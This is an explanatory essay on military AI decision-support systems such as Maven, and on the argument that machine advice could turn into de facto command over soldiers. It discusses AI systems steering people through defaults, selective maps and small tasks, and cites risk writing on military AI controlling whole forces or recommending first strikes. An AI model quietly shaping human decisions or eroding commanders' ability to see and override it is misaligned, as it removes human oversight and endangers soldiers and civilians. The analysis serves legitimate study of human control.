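# When AI Systems Direct Soldiers: How Decision Support Could Become Machine Command

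## Decision support, command and human control: the basic terms

A military decision-support system is software that gives a human decision-maker information, predictions or recommendations and formally leaves the decision to that person. Armed forces used such tools, including weather models, early-warning systems and simulations of entire campaigns, long before the present wave of artificial intelligence (AI). Systems that use machine learning can now also identify vehicles in drone video, propose which ones to attack, match each with an aircraft and draft a strike plan, which an officer then approves or rejects.

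How much that approval matters is disputed. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that a person may formally authorise the use of force when software has already shaped the choice. If they are right, soldiers could carry out a machine's selections even though every order bears a human name. Whether that can happen depends on how an armed force turns a decision into action and where software enters that process.

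### Orders and the chain of command

A chain of command is the line of authority along which orders pass down and responsibility passes up. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), a doctrine manual, defines an order as a spoken, written or signaled communication that conveys instructions from superiors to subordinates. Suppose a division has to cross a river. Its commander assigns one brigade to make the crossing and another to guard the flank. Each brigade commander plans the assigned task and issues orders to battalions, whose commanders do the same for their companies. Reports go back up the same chain.

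The manual defines command as the authority that a commander lawfully exercises over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment. It belongs to an individual, never to a headquarters, and its legal backing distinguishes a military commander from a civilian manager. Commanders may delegate authority to deputies and staff, but they remain responsible for what their subordinates do with it. A computer program has no rank and cannot be held accountable, so by this definition no AI system commands anyone, however strongly it influences what soldiers do.

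Control means regulating forces so that they accomplish the mission as the commander intends. It includes giving direction, receiving feedback, and collecting and passing on information. The U.S. Army regards it as more science than art, because staffs can measure much of what it depends on, such as rates of movement, consumption of supplies and the effects of weapons. Computers are well suited to these calculations, and decision-support systems are used mainly for control. Command and control are hard to separate, though. Command is impossible without control, according to the manual, and a commander who follows a battle on a display depends on whatever supplies the information shown.

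Under mission command, the commander states the result and the purpose, and the subordinate chooses the means. It is the American version of an idea that Prussian reformers developed in the nineteenth century. The manual's example is a letter of April 1864 in which Ulysses S. Grant told William T. Sherman to break up the Confederate army facing him and push into the enemy's interior. Grant left Sherman "free to execute" the task in his own way and asked only to see his plan, which Sherman sent within a week. Subordinates still follow their orders until the situation makes those orders unsuitable. They then have a duty to act within the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired end state.

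This arrangement works only if the subordinate understands the purpose, and armies have routines for checking this. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them researchers with the U.S. Army, describe two. In a confirmation brief, subordinates restate the mission and the intent and outline their tasks. In a back brief, they explain in detail how they will proceed, and the commander corrects the plan where necessary. Both are conversations, so either side can discover that the other has misunderstood.

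New technology puts pressure on this model by changing what commanders can do. In *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, Simonetti and Tripodi (2020) warn that a commander who can see and reach almost every unit over a network may stop behaving like a coach and start behaving like a chess player. David Kumashiro, then a U.S. Air Force brigadier general, suggested a different change at the conference covered in Breaking Defense's *The Art of Command, The Science of AI*. He said a program could embody part of the commander's intent, which would let commanders adjust the settings of everyone's AI advisers as well as instruct people. It is easier for a subordinate to get an explanation of that intent from a commander than from a setting.

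### One decision, from sensor to strike

John Boyd, a U.S. Air Force colonel, divided decision-making in combat into four phases: observe, orient, decide and act. The cycle repeats because every action changes the situation. Simonetti and Tripodi, following Marine Corps doctrine, treat this cycle as the basic sequence of command and control. A hypothetical case from Rosen and Anderson-Samways shows where a decision-support system enters the cycle.

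During observation, the system combines material such as intercepted calls between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles, and social media posts in which civilians mention unusual military movement. To orient is to work out what this material means. The system helps by producing a ranked list of targets. For each target, it gives a level of confidence, the sources, and an estimate of the harm a strike would do to civilians nearby.

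A targeting analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. The system pairs available aircraft or other platforms with munitions. Then new intelligence indicates that the target is about to move, and the analyst asks for new options using only what is already on station. The system returns a revised option, notes that the available munition has a larger blast radius, and updates its estimate of civilian harm. In the decision phase, the authorising commander and a military lawyer weigh the risk that the target escapes against the added danger to civilians. If the commander approves, a crew carries out the strike, and sensors record the effect for the next round of targeting.

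The people in this story make a real choice, and they can make it because the system displayed the blast radius. If it had omitted the blast radius or ranked a different target first, the same people with the same powers would have had a different discussion. Simonetti and Tripodi expected automation to speed up observation, orientation and action, but the decision itself to still require human judgment and experience. The case above is compatible with their expectation, which leaves open how much is left for people to judge once software has done the observing and orienting.

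Some of the outputs also deserve more trust than others, though they may look equally precise on a screen. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) sorts the proposed uses into situational awareness, planning and execution, and prediction. A forecast of where a ballistic missile will land rests on well-understood physics, but there is no comparable basis for predicting an uprising or an enemy commander's next move. Few tactical or operational models that go beyond physics have ever been adequately validated.

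### Autonomous weapons and the loop

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The output of a decision-support system, by contrast, has an effect only when somebody acts on it. Probasco and colleagues limit decision support to cases in which a human uses an AI system to make a decision. They exclude the physical control of weapons, such as guiding a missile in its last phase of flight or steering a drone swarm.

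Military writers usually describe human involvement in terms of a "loop", the cycle from detecting a target to attacking it. Breaking Defense defines a human as in the loop if the automation cannot act without human approval. A human is on the loop if the automation can act by itself while a person monitors it and can override it or shut it off, as in short-range missile defence, where nobody could react in time to approve each shot. A human is out of the loop if the machine acts and nobody can approve or stop what it does.

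Real weapons can fit more than one of these categories. A sailor launches the U.S. Navy's Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile against a specific ship. On arrival, the missile's computer has to find that ship despite jamming and distinguish it from decoys and other vessels, some possibly civilian. The human is in the loop at launch, but which category applies during the search is debatable.

Decision support exposes a different weakness in the vocabulary. The three positions describe whether a person can permit or stop an action, but not what the person knows. An officer who studies a target for an hour and an officer who clicks "approve" after three seconds are both in the loop. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* contrasts older fire-and-forget munitions, which carry out a decision a human has already made, with AI in targeting, which affects how people reach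 the decision.

### What systems in use do in 2026

The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir builds for the U.S. military. It grew out of Project Maven, a programme the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to the forces, at first to analyse drone footage. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the system using public demonstrations, interviews and unpublished company documents. Maven puts many kinds of data on one map. In 2024, U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in live video with a yellow box. When a user selects one, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could strike it, and shows the time to strike, the distance and the fuel required. The user can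 then order the strike and watch the result in the same interface. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that staff previously needed eight or nine systems for this work.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, let users question Maven in ordinary language and ask it for courses of action. Maven used Anthropic's Claude for this until the company fell out with the Pentagon over limits on the model's use. According to Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026), OpenAI has since replaced Anthropic, and NATO acquired Maven in March 2025.

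Maven's use has spread beyond specialists. CSIS put the number of users at more than 20,000 in May 2025, and in September 2026 *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) cited a Pentagon official for the figure in its title. The following month the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, including reserves, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). That article also reports officials' claim that they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. The number shows the scale of use, but it does not separate targets the software nominated from those analysts found themselves, or include how many nominations reviewers rejected.

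Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, comes closer to giving unprompted advice. According to War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff*, it continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and generates options for commanders within seconds, but people still select the targets. The article also describes a 2025 test of plan drafting at Nellis Air Force Base. An AI system produced courses of action in under a minute, and evaluators rated 97 percent of them viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their courses of action were rated viable. The comparison overstates the AI system's advantage, because the vendor had cleaned and translated the data beforehand and the trial lasted only two weeks. One operator called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish.

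The United States publishes more about its systems than most countries, so public information is skewed toward American systems. Probasco and colleagues list comparable products from the French company Thales and the Chinese company StarSee, as well as official statements of interest from Russia, Japan and Australia. Vendors' advertising is weak evidence of what military units use, but demand clearly extends beyond the United States.

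### Formal authority and de facto control

In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, head of U.S. Central Command, told reporters that humans always make the final decision on whether to engage a target, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. His statement concerns formal authority, the recognised right to decide or give orders. De facto control is the power to determine what is done in practice, with or without that right.

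An officer can have full formal authority to reject a system's recommended targets and still have almost no de facto control over whether the right places are bombed. Suppose an officer on a night shift receives a list of targets, each with a location, a category and a confidence score. The rules allow her to reject any of them, and no superior would punish her for it. But she cannot open the intercepts behind the scores, has no second source, and does not know how often the system has been wrong about similar buildings, so she has no reason to reject one target rather than another. If she approves them all, the system has determined what the aircraft will hit. If she rejects every fifth entry to show that she is paying attention, she will discard good targets as readily as bad ones. Her approval is rubber-stamping, meaning approval without a check that could have led to a rejection.

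Outdated data alone can prevent a reviewer from seeing that a target is wrong. On the first day of the Iran war, an American cruise missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) summarises a preliminary military assessment, which found that intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long since become a school. It is unclear whether AI played a part, and officials told *The New York Times* that human error was more likely the cause. Either way, an officer who checked the target only against those maps would have found nothing wrong with it.

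Dependence on others is normal in a headquarters, which is the obvious objection to the example. Madison and colleagues point out that commanders have always relied on staff to process information and make recommendations, because modern operations are too complex for one person to grasp. A trusted chief of staff may have considerable de facto control without anyone thinking the chain of command has broken. But a commander can question the chief of staff, knows something of their record, and can dismiss them if they prove unreliable. Whether an officer can do the equivalent with software depends on the system's design, training and the time available.

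Meaningful human control means having enough information, time and power to change the outcome. Madison and colleagues note that pressing a button when a computer indicates it, without understanding, falls short of this. Writers on human-machine teams call a team a centaur when humans direct the machines and a minotaur when an AI system directs the humans. Knowing who holds formal authority is not enough to tell which kind of team a headquarters has become.

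Better access to evidence would help the officer on the night shift, but it would not guarantee a better decision. Even with the intercepts open and an hour to read them, she might approve a target that they contradict. Automation bias is this tendency to follow a machine's output despite warning signs or available evidence against it.

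## The argument that machine advice turns into orders

In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, the philosophers Sparrow and Henschke (2023) expect soldiers to end up treating AI systems' recommendations as orders, and they think armed forces will have good reasons to let this happen. This can happen without anyone putting a machine in command, as long as many people repeatedly follow advice that is usually right. Their claim goes beyond individual mistakes, such as an officer approving a bad target because a screen recommends it, which her superiors can address with better training or a second reviewer.

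### From Adams to the minotaur

The idea began as a worry about speed in Adams's *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (2001), an article in the U.S. Army War College's journal. As Sparrow and Henschke summarise it, AI accelerates battle and leaves people less time to decide, until armed forces can hardly avoid handing many decisions to machines. In this account, people lose control because they are too slow, whether or not they trust the machine or feel a duty to obey it.

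Later writers applied the same reasoning to headquarters. Common Dreams' *Robot Generals* (2020) reports that U.S. strategists think machines must replace people even at senior levels of command, because sensors produce more information than anyone can follow and battles that once took weeks may be over in hours or minutes. Machines could then issue orders to combat units on where and when to attack. Simonetti and Tripodi also write that the search for speed could end in a "hyperwar", in which people might make almost none of the decisions in Boyd's cycle.

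Analysts have made similar predictions before. In *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*, Herr (2015) traced the claim that human performance would soon matter much less in combat back to the 1960s, and he thought the latest version was exaggerated too. The minotaur argument is compatible with his scepticism because it assumes that wars will still need large numbers of people, but it differs over the work those people will do.

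Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, gave humans the leading role. In a 2016 article, which Sparrow and Henschke criticise, he argued that teams of humans and machines would usually outperform either alone. Machines combine large amounts of data, react quickly and strike precisely, while people cope better with complex and unexpected situations and can exercise moral judgment. He called this centaur warfighting, after the creature with a man's upper body and a horse's legs. His model was a U.S. system that shoots down incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Radar and a computer control its rapid-firing gun and could engage targets unaided, but doctrine requires a person to authorise each engagement to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces. Scharre also counted as centaurs teams in which the person is only on the loop, supervising the machine and able to intervene.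 He thought such teams might become more common, and even necessary, as battle sped up.

Sparrow and Henschke keep the mixed team but swap the roles. They compare it to a minotaur, which has a bull's head on a man's body, because an AI system identifies targets and sets priorities while people carry, load, repair and fight.

Research on global catastrophic risk came close to this idea in 2018. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, list functions that an advanced military AI would probably have. One is direct control of every unit in a country's defence system, and the units include humans as well as drones, ships and nuclear weapons. They warn that a planning system might recommend striking first before the chance is lost, and that a system in control of a whole military could spread a wrong command. Turchin, in *Could slaughterbots wipe out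 humanity?*, adds that AI for planning and coordination would make any army deadlier, even one without drones. These passages assume the system already has control and do not explain why an officer would start to obey it.

Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, also discuss an AI that can only give advice. They warn that its advice could look good but have remote effects nobody foresees. In their example, taken from the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, people ask a system to stop population growth, and it recommends a toothpaste and, separately, a treatment for baldness. Each product activates a gene, and the two genes are dangerous only in combination. People are free to ignore the advice but follow it because it seems beneficial. The argument that advice turns into orders comes from Sparrow and Henschke.

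### The five premises

Sparrow and Henschke do not number their premises, but their argument relies on five:

1. AI systems do the mental work of war better than robots do the physical work.
2. People tend to defer to a system whose advice has usually been right.
3. A soldier who defies a better-informed adviser puts the unit in danger.
4. Faster battle leaves people less time to decide for themselves.
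5. Competition rewards armed forces whose members comply.

If all five hold, AI systems will increasingly choose goals and targets, and people will carry out those choices.

The machine directs the team and humans do the physical work because AI is more advanced than robotics. Moving through mud, snow or a city under fire takes constant judgments about surfaces, routes and the intentions of others, which soldiers make without thinking. Clearing a building, loading heavy weapons and servicing a ship's engines also require human bodies. But Sparrow and Henschke think existing or near-future AI could plan a ship's route, control its air defences and rank its targets. They think the success of drones has hidden this gap between AI and robotics, because an aircraft meets few obstacles and needs no hands. Some warehouses already divide work this way, with handheld devices directing workers to the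 goods.

Critics such as Scharre doubt that machines can judge which targets are lawful. Sparrow and Henschke reply that the setting often makes this easy, because in a particular engagement every enemy submarine, tank or fighter aircraft may be a legitimate target, and existing AI can tell these from civilian objects. Their reply works better at sea than in a town, where the question is often whether a particular person is taking part in the fighting. Armies also need infantry most in towns, so human bodies are hardest to replace in some of the places where machine judgment is most doubtful.

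The premises about deference and danger explain different kinds of compliance. Automation bias explains why soldiers obey bad advice, but a soldier can follow good advice without any bias. She sees one street, while the system may draw on drones, satellites, helmet cameras and intercepted signals. If the system has a good record, she risks her life and the lives of the people around her by trusting her own view instead. An observer who sees her comply cannot tell whether she does so because of bias or because of the danger. With a few more minutes she might check the advice herself, but faster battle leaves no time for this.

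The argument holds that competition will turn these individual habits into the normal practice of armies, because a force that pauses for human deliberation loses to one that does not, and others copy the winner. A CSIS article describes a related fear among scholars, that the perceived benefit of being first with AI will drive rival states into a spiral of insecurity. This could happen even if the systems are poor, because states need only believe in the benefit.

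In combat, though, complying quickly with a machine's advice gives an army an advantage only if the advice is good. Armed forces also buy these systems and write the rules for using them in peacetime, when they cannot see which approach wins. Sparrow and Henschke concede that military simulations do not yet represent weapons, units and terrain well enough to produce a machine general. The same weakness makes it hard for armies to use simulations to learn how far to trust a machine adviser. Competition might therefore push armies towards compliance well before anyone knows whether it helps them.

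### How advice gains the force of an order

Sparrow and Henschke predict that AI advice will eventually have "the psychological, or even normative and institutional, force of orders". A soldier can be under any one of these three pressures without the others.

Psychological force is the feeling that one cannot say no. When a headset marks a doorway as a threat, a sergeant will find it hard to lead her squad past it, whatever she thinks of the software. Normative force concerns what she ought to do. If the system really does detect threats better than she can, ignoring it is reckless, and her comrades would be right to resent it. Thinking more carefully about her duty to the squad may make her feel more strongly bound to comply, since this pressure does not come from weak reasoning.

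Institutional force comes from rules, records and careers. *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, a chapter by the Oxford philosopher Simpson, suggests that this force can favour human judgment at first and the machine's advice later. A commander who rejects a strange recommendation can defend herself by citing accepted military wisdom. But once her military has tested and authorised a system, she can also defend following it, and Simpson thinks she would escape blame if the result was bad. She then has to explain any decision to override the system.

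Institutions can even lead people to support systems they do not trust. In the Army War College podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)* (Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke), the instructor Paul Lushenko said that military culture had taught senior officers to back AI capabilities they distrust, because the top ranks believe the technology will transform war. Such an officer may press subordinates to follow advice that he privately doubts.

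### Four stages, from advice to the shaping of action

The change from advice to command can be described in four stages. This scheme is a reconstruction, not one that Sparrow and Henschke propose or a record of what any army has done. The stages differ in who sets the goal, who can refuse and with what consequences, and who can change the system.

| Stage | Who sets the goal | Who can refuse, and at what cost | Who can change the system |
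|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The human leader | The leader, who risks only being wrong | The leader can switch it off, and the unit can get faults corrected |
| Default | The human leader, but the system supplies the plan | The leader, who loses time and support and has to give a reason | Staff at a higher headquarters |
| Order | The system, within a human commander's mission | Only someone with permission, since refusal otherwise counts as disobedience | The headquarters that requires compliance |
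| Shaping of action | The system, through tasks whose purpose the unit may not know | Anyone can refuse a task, but nobody in the unit sees the alternatives | Those who maintain the software and its settings |

Suppose a lieutenant tells an infantry squad to reach a bridge on the far side of a village before dark. The soldiers wear headsets linked to an AI system that, at this stage, only gives advice. The sergeant plans to take the main street. Her display marks a house there as a probable machine-gun position and suggests a lane through an orchard instead. She asks a corporal who watched the house that morning, then takes whichever route she thinks is better. Nobody records whether she agreed with the suggestion. If the display keeps marking empty houses as threats, she turns it off and reports the fault.

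A year later, the orchard route loads into every headset automatically unless she cancels it within thirty seconds. The mortar crew has already planned its fire around that route. She still has every right to choose the street, but the default has made that harder. To cancel, she has to enter a reason, and she loses the mortars until the crew has a new plan. An imagined crisis in Military Strategy Magazine shows the same pressure at a higher level. Drafted strike orders that nobody asked for appear on an officer's screen, and a warning lists the added risk from delay as 42 percent per minute. A junior colleague says the system was almost always right in training.

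The stage of orders begins when the battalion commander issues a standing instruction that squads must carry out the tasks on their displays unless the lieutenant grants an exception by radio. The sergeant's display used to propose a route to the bridge. Now it shows an order to occupy a mill and hold it until 16:40, because the system has calculated that another squad can then cross more safely. She and her soldiers have become directed operators, people who act on goals or instructions that an AI system generates. The order legally comes from the battalion commander, although he does not know about the mill.

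In the last stage, nobody tells the sergeant about the mill either. Each soldier receives one small task at a time, such as moving to a wall or watching a window. The map shows only the lanes that fit the system's plan, and ammunition arrives where the plan requires it. A soldier can refuse to go to the wall, but he can't tell whether refusing would spoil an attack or save the squad from a mistake. The battalion commander can withdraw his standing instruction in an afternoon, but before he can correct the tasks and the map, he has to learn which settings produced them.

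The formal authority of the lieutenant and the battalion commander stays the same throughout. Only the duty to comply requires a written rule, so an army could reach the other stages without any decision that an outsider would notice. *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, an essay on the future of warfare, says technology could stop being a human-controlled tool "gradually, even invisibly", though probably not within a decade or two. The stages may also occur in a different order. A map that hides some lanes shapes what the squad does from the first day, even if everyone regards the system as an adviser.

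### Whether following advice amounts to being commanded

A driver who takes every turn a navigation app suggests is still in charge, because she chose the destination and would ignore the app if it directed her into a lake. The sergeant at the advice stage is also still in charge, even if she accepts the system's route a hundred times in a row because it is the best one each time.

This creates a problem for Sparrow and Henschke's claim that a team is already a minotaur if the person in the loop is unlikely to contradict the machine. They suspect that this is true of Scharre's own example, the gun that shoots down rockets and shells, and of the Phalanx, a gun that protects ships against missiles. But operators may rarely disagree with the machine because they are passive or because it is almost always right. Finding out which would require looking at cases in which the machine was wrong and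 the operator had the evidence and time to notice. An operator who usually stopped the machine in those cases would still have control, even if such cases were rare. There may be no such cases with a weapon that has to fire within seconds, which suggests that speed has removed the operator's control even if she does not defer to the machine.

A team can also have a machine in charge at one level and a human at the next. Sparrow and Henschke accept this and call the contrast between centaurs and minotaurs overstated. They hope human officers would command AI squad leaders, and they presume civilian leaders would set the war aims of an AI general. In the podcast with Lushenko and colleagues, Sparrow went further and said that telling a machine to occupy a territory or win a war hands over the wrong level of decision.

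How much reassurance this gives depends on what the humans above can see and change. The battalion commander in the example knows that the squad should reach the bridge, and he can withdraw his instruction. If he also learns about the mill in time to object, the army as a whole is still a centaur, although the squad is part of a minotaur. If he learns only that the bridge has fallen, he had no say in the choices in between. Many such small choices could together commit an army to a battle that no general planned. Johnson, who writes about automating Boyd's decision cycle, argues that confining AI to tactical decisions will do little to limit its effects on strategy.

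Others reject the question of who is in command altogether. The Internet Governance Project's *From Substitution to Augmentation* (2025) argues that the debate wrongly treats humans and machines as interchangeable competitors, when new technology has historically strengthened the human combatant. It objects even to the term "teaming", because that implies two partners of the same kind. The historical point is reasonable, but earlier weapons such as the rifle did not tell soldiers where to go. The tests for the four stages also apply whether or not the machine is seen as a rival, because they concern which people can set goals, refuse and make changes. Software could, for example, give a general more of that power while leaving a sergeant with less.

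### The commander who still signs the orders

Simpson seems to directly deny the minotaur argument. He thinks no commander will give up the right to issue orders, if only because commanders who did so would make themselves redundant. An AI system will recommend courses of action, and a person will reject, modify or adopt them. Yet he finds a moral problem in this arrangement, which he introduces using a board game.

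In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. AlphaGo estimated a 1-in-10,000 chance that a human would have played its 37th move in the second game. The move shocked commentators. Fan Hui, the European champion, who was judging the match, at first thought it was bad, but later commentary treated it as the move that won the game. Simpson gives two reasons why a program can surprise experts. AlphaGo had played against itself thousands of times and could test moves that people had dismissed. It also maximised only its chance of winning, so it would choose a 90 percent chance of a narrow victory over an 89 percent chance of a crushing one. A human expert could not check the move by working through the alternatives, because a game of go can develop in about 10 to the power of 360 ways.

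Simpson calls this quality unpredictable brilliance and expects military systems to have it. In his example, a system recommends sending a tank into a town, where an officer would normally send infantry on foot because tanks are vulnerable there. But the system may have calculated that the town probably holds no enemy infantry, and that a tank is fast and powerful enough to drive the enemy from unfinished positions on the far side that block a crucial bridge. The commander may see none of these calculations. She risks losing both the tank and the bridge if she accepts the plan, and a decisive advantage if she rejects it. An unusual plan also tends to shift danger from some of her soldiers to others, who may never know about the change.

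The commander has only the system's general reliability to go on. Simpson concludes that much of the moral responsibility for the outcome passes to the institutions that tested and authorised the system, and that the commander loses both her claim to praise and her liability to blame. He compares her with a doctor whose diagnostic software gets better results than doctors do. Once the doctor has confirmed that the software suits the case, she has little left to do except adopt its recommendation. In his view, a commander has a duty to comply if her armed force knows that the recommendation will better achieve her objective with less risk to her troops and to civilians.

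Simpson rejects the idea that commanders will hand over their power to give orders, but he gives the best reason to think that this power could become empty. If a commander has a duty to adopt the machine's plan, she signs an order whose content she did not choose. The headquarters may then still be a minotaur, in which a machine directs humans, even though she is in the centre of the loop.

This duty is weakest for surprising recommendations, because it applies when the armed force knows that the recommendation is better, and it knows least about surprising ones. Simpson himself says that nobody can know in advance whether such a plan carries less risk than a conventional one. Nobody can know afterwards either, because the conventional plan was never tried. Exercises help, but they do not test the system against the actual enemy, who also adapts during a war. A good record over thousands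 of routine supply routes is a sound reason to accept the next route, but a much weaker reason to accept a recommendation to send a tank into a town.

### Scharre's answer and the progress of robots

Scharre's case for centaurs predates the minotaur article but already contains an answer to it. War keeps producing complex, unexpected situations that machines handle badly, so an army that let machines lead would fail where judgment mattered most, and competition would favour the centaur. Johnson supports this view with Boyd's idea of orientation, in which perception, emotion and rules of thumb help people make sense of something new. He connects this idea with mission command and with what the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz called military genius. The CSIS article similarly argues that human intervention remains critical, because models that find patterns in data lack the wider strategic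 context.

These are good reasons to keep people in charge, but they do not show that people will stay in charge. The unexpected situation may come after the system has been right for months and the army has arranged its staff, training and rules around following its advice. By then the commander may have better judgment than the system but lack the information and the habit needed to use it.

Scharre's later work complicates his answer. In books and articles that Simpson cites, he describes the "alien" reasoning of AI systems. In simulated dogfights, an AI pilot beat a human 5–0, partly with head-on gun attacks so dangerous that air forces forbid them in training. Scharre expects the most successful armed forces to be those that understand and use this kind of reasoning. Humans would still be the users, but Simpson's example of the commander, the tank and the town shows that they may be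 able to understand little of the reasoning.

Better robots would threaten a different premise of the minotaur argument, that armies need human bodies for tasks such as loading weapons and clearing buildings. Only progress on tasks like these would weaken that premise. Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises charitable donors, noted in 2026 that autonomous drones had become a regular feature of the war in Ukraine and that the U.S. military had established an Autonomous Warfare Command in April. It also mentioned early reports of a Ukrainian drone that locks onto a soldier's face before it fires. These are advances in the air, where Sparrow and Henschke had already granted that robots do well, and they are not evidence that a robot can carry shells through mud or search a cellar.

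The premise also depends on the gap between what ground robots can do and how well AI does mental work. Even if ground robots have improved since 2023, AI has improved at mental work over the same period, as the planning test at Nellis Air Force Base suggests, so the gap could be as wide as before.

Closing the gap would not put people back in charge, either. If robots took over the fighting while AI systems kept choosing the targets, machines would no longer direct soldiers, because no soldiers would be left on the team. The force would be autonomous rather than a centaur. Sparrow and Henschke add that the software that robots need to handle a disorderly physical world could also make AI better at planning and at directing armies.

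### The ethics of command by machines

Sparrow and Henschke think there is a strong moral case for minotaur teams. They argue that handing some functions of command to AI as battle speeds up will help prevent soldiers from killing their own side. Commanders also owe it to their troops not to expose them to unnecessary risk, and a team that finds and ranks targets quickly gives the enemy fewer chances to fire. Finally, if minotaurs defeat centaurs, a state that fights in a just cause has a moral reason to use them. This last argument depends on the state judging its own cause correctly, and its enemy may reason the same way. The other two depend on the machine being right, since a system that misidentifies a friendly patrol can cause the deaths it was supposed to prevent.

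A simple objection is that machines will not care about the people they command. An AI general might sacrifice soldiers to clear the way for a valuable robot. Sparrow and Henschke separate two worries in this objection. The first is that machines will waste lives. This is a doubt about their competence, and evidence that minotaur teams win battles with fewer losses should eventually settle it. The second is that a machine should not be deciding about human lives at all, which casualty figures cannot settle.

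They set out this deeper worry in two ways. The first draws on Immanuel Kant, who held that people must always treat one another as ends and never solely as means. Human beings have free will, and it is difficult to see how a machine could respect it. The second comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that people are unfree when they are subject to someone else's arbitrary power. Laws are compatible with freedom if they result from deliberation that considers citizens' interests. A machine cannot take part in giving and answering reasons, so any power it has over people seems arbitrary.

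Sparrow and Henschke see merit in both objections but point out that human command raises the same problems. Officers send soldiers to die for purposes larger than the soldiers' own. Soldiers accept this when they enlist, and afterwards they are arguably subject to their superiors' arbitrary power.

This reply works better against the Kantian objection than against the republican one. The people who adopt a system can show respect for soldiers by choosing the one that protects them best, even if the system itself respects nobody. The reply does less to excuse arbitrary power. Human command is less arbitrary where a sergeant can question a lieutenant, explain her plan in a back brief and depart from an order that no longer fits the situation. In the village, the sergeant can still appeal to the lieutenant as long as the lieutenant can grant an exception. But when the system works through small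 tasks and a selective map, she cannot contest the decision about the mill because she does not know it has been made.

Simpson would give less weight to the commander's wish for an explanation. He argues that a patient may refuse a treatment nobody can explain and accept worse odds, because the risk is the patient's own, but that a commander may not do this with other people's lives. Her task is to achieve the objective with as little danger to her troops and civilians as possible, and she cannot trade that against softer values such as being able to explain a decision. However, explanation also has a practical use in war. If the system's explanation includes the claim that there are no enemy infantry in the town, a scout who saw them there that morning can correct it, whereas without the explanation nobody would know that the scout's report matters.

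Even after their reply, Sparrow and Henschke still sense that something is wrong with giving machines authority to send people to their deaths. Doing so seems to express the idea that machines matter more than humans, or are at least better. In the podcast with Lushenko and colleagues, Sparrow added that a computer will not feel regret or stand trial, and cannot explain to a family why their son has come home in a body bag. He also imagined a soldier at a checkpoint in occupied territory telling a local resident, "A computer told me to be here." Henschke expected civilians to distrust an invading force that let AI make its strategic decisions, even if the force obeyed the laws of war and had come on a humanitarian mission.

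A society could decide that none of the benefits justify putting soldiers under the command of machines. Sparrow and Henschke warn that it would then have to defend this intuition more clearly than anyone has so far. They add that a clear defence would have consequences for weapons, because if it is wrong for a machine to tell a soldier what to do, it is hard to see how it could be acceptable for a machine to kill one.

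## Why people defer to machine advice

The minotaur argument depends on people tending to defer to a system whose advice has usually been right. Experiments support a weaker claim: people often follow machine advice that they should reject, but they also reject good advice.

People have died both because operators trusted a machine too much and because they trusted it too little. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which the American Patriot air-defence system's automated tracking and identification failed and three people died. The organisation's established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings also contributed, and the accidents are usually cited as examples of automation bias. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and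 Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted its own wrong judgment instead. On this account, the shootdown is an example of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is more reliable than the alternative.

Automation bias can lead operators to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the system raised no alarm (an error of omission).

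### When following the machine is the right choice

Deference is often sensible. Suppose an analyst must classify each of 1,000 vehicles in drone video as military or civilian. She is right 80 percent of the time alone, and a system that suggests answers is right 95 percent of the time. She would make 200 mistakes working alone but 50 if she always accepted the system's answers.

The system's 50 mistakes may have something in common, though. Suppose 40 of them are ambulances of a local type missing from its training data, which she would recognise at once, and she would get the other 10 wrong too. The remaining 190 of her 200 mistakes are then vehicles that the system gets right. She and the system disagree about 230 vehicles, and the system is right about 190 of them, or about 83 percent. Her disagreement alone is therefore a poor reason to overrule it.

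She needs a sign that distinguishes the 40 ambulances from the 190 vehicles she would misjudge. Suppose all the ambulances have white roofs, and so do 30 of the 190. If she overrules the system only when she sees a white roof, she corrects 40 mistakes and adds 30. If 60 of the 190 had white roofs, the same rule would add more mistakes than it corrected.

How bad each mistake is also matters. If mistaking an ambulance for a military vehicle is five times as bad as any other mistake, she does slightly better by always relying on her own weaker judgment, which loses 200 points, than by always accepting the system's answer, which loses 210.

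The 95 percent figure also describes past performance. The enemy may learn what fools the system and copy it. Once such cases exceed about 165 in every 1,000, the analyst will be right in most disagreements, even if her screen looks the same.

### How deference builds up

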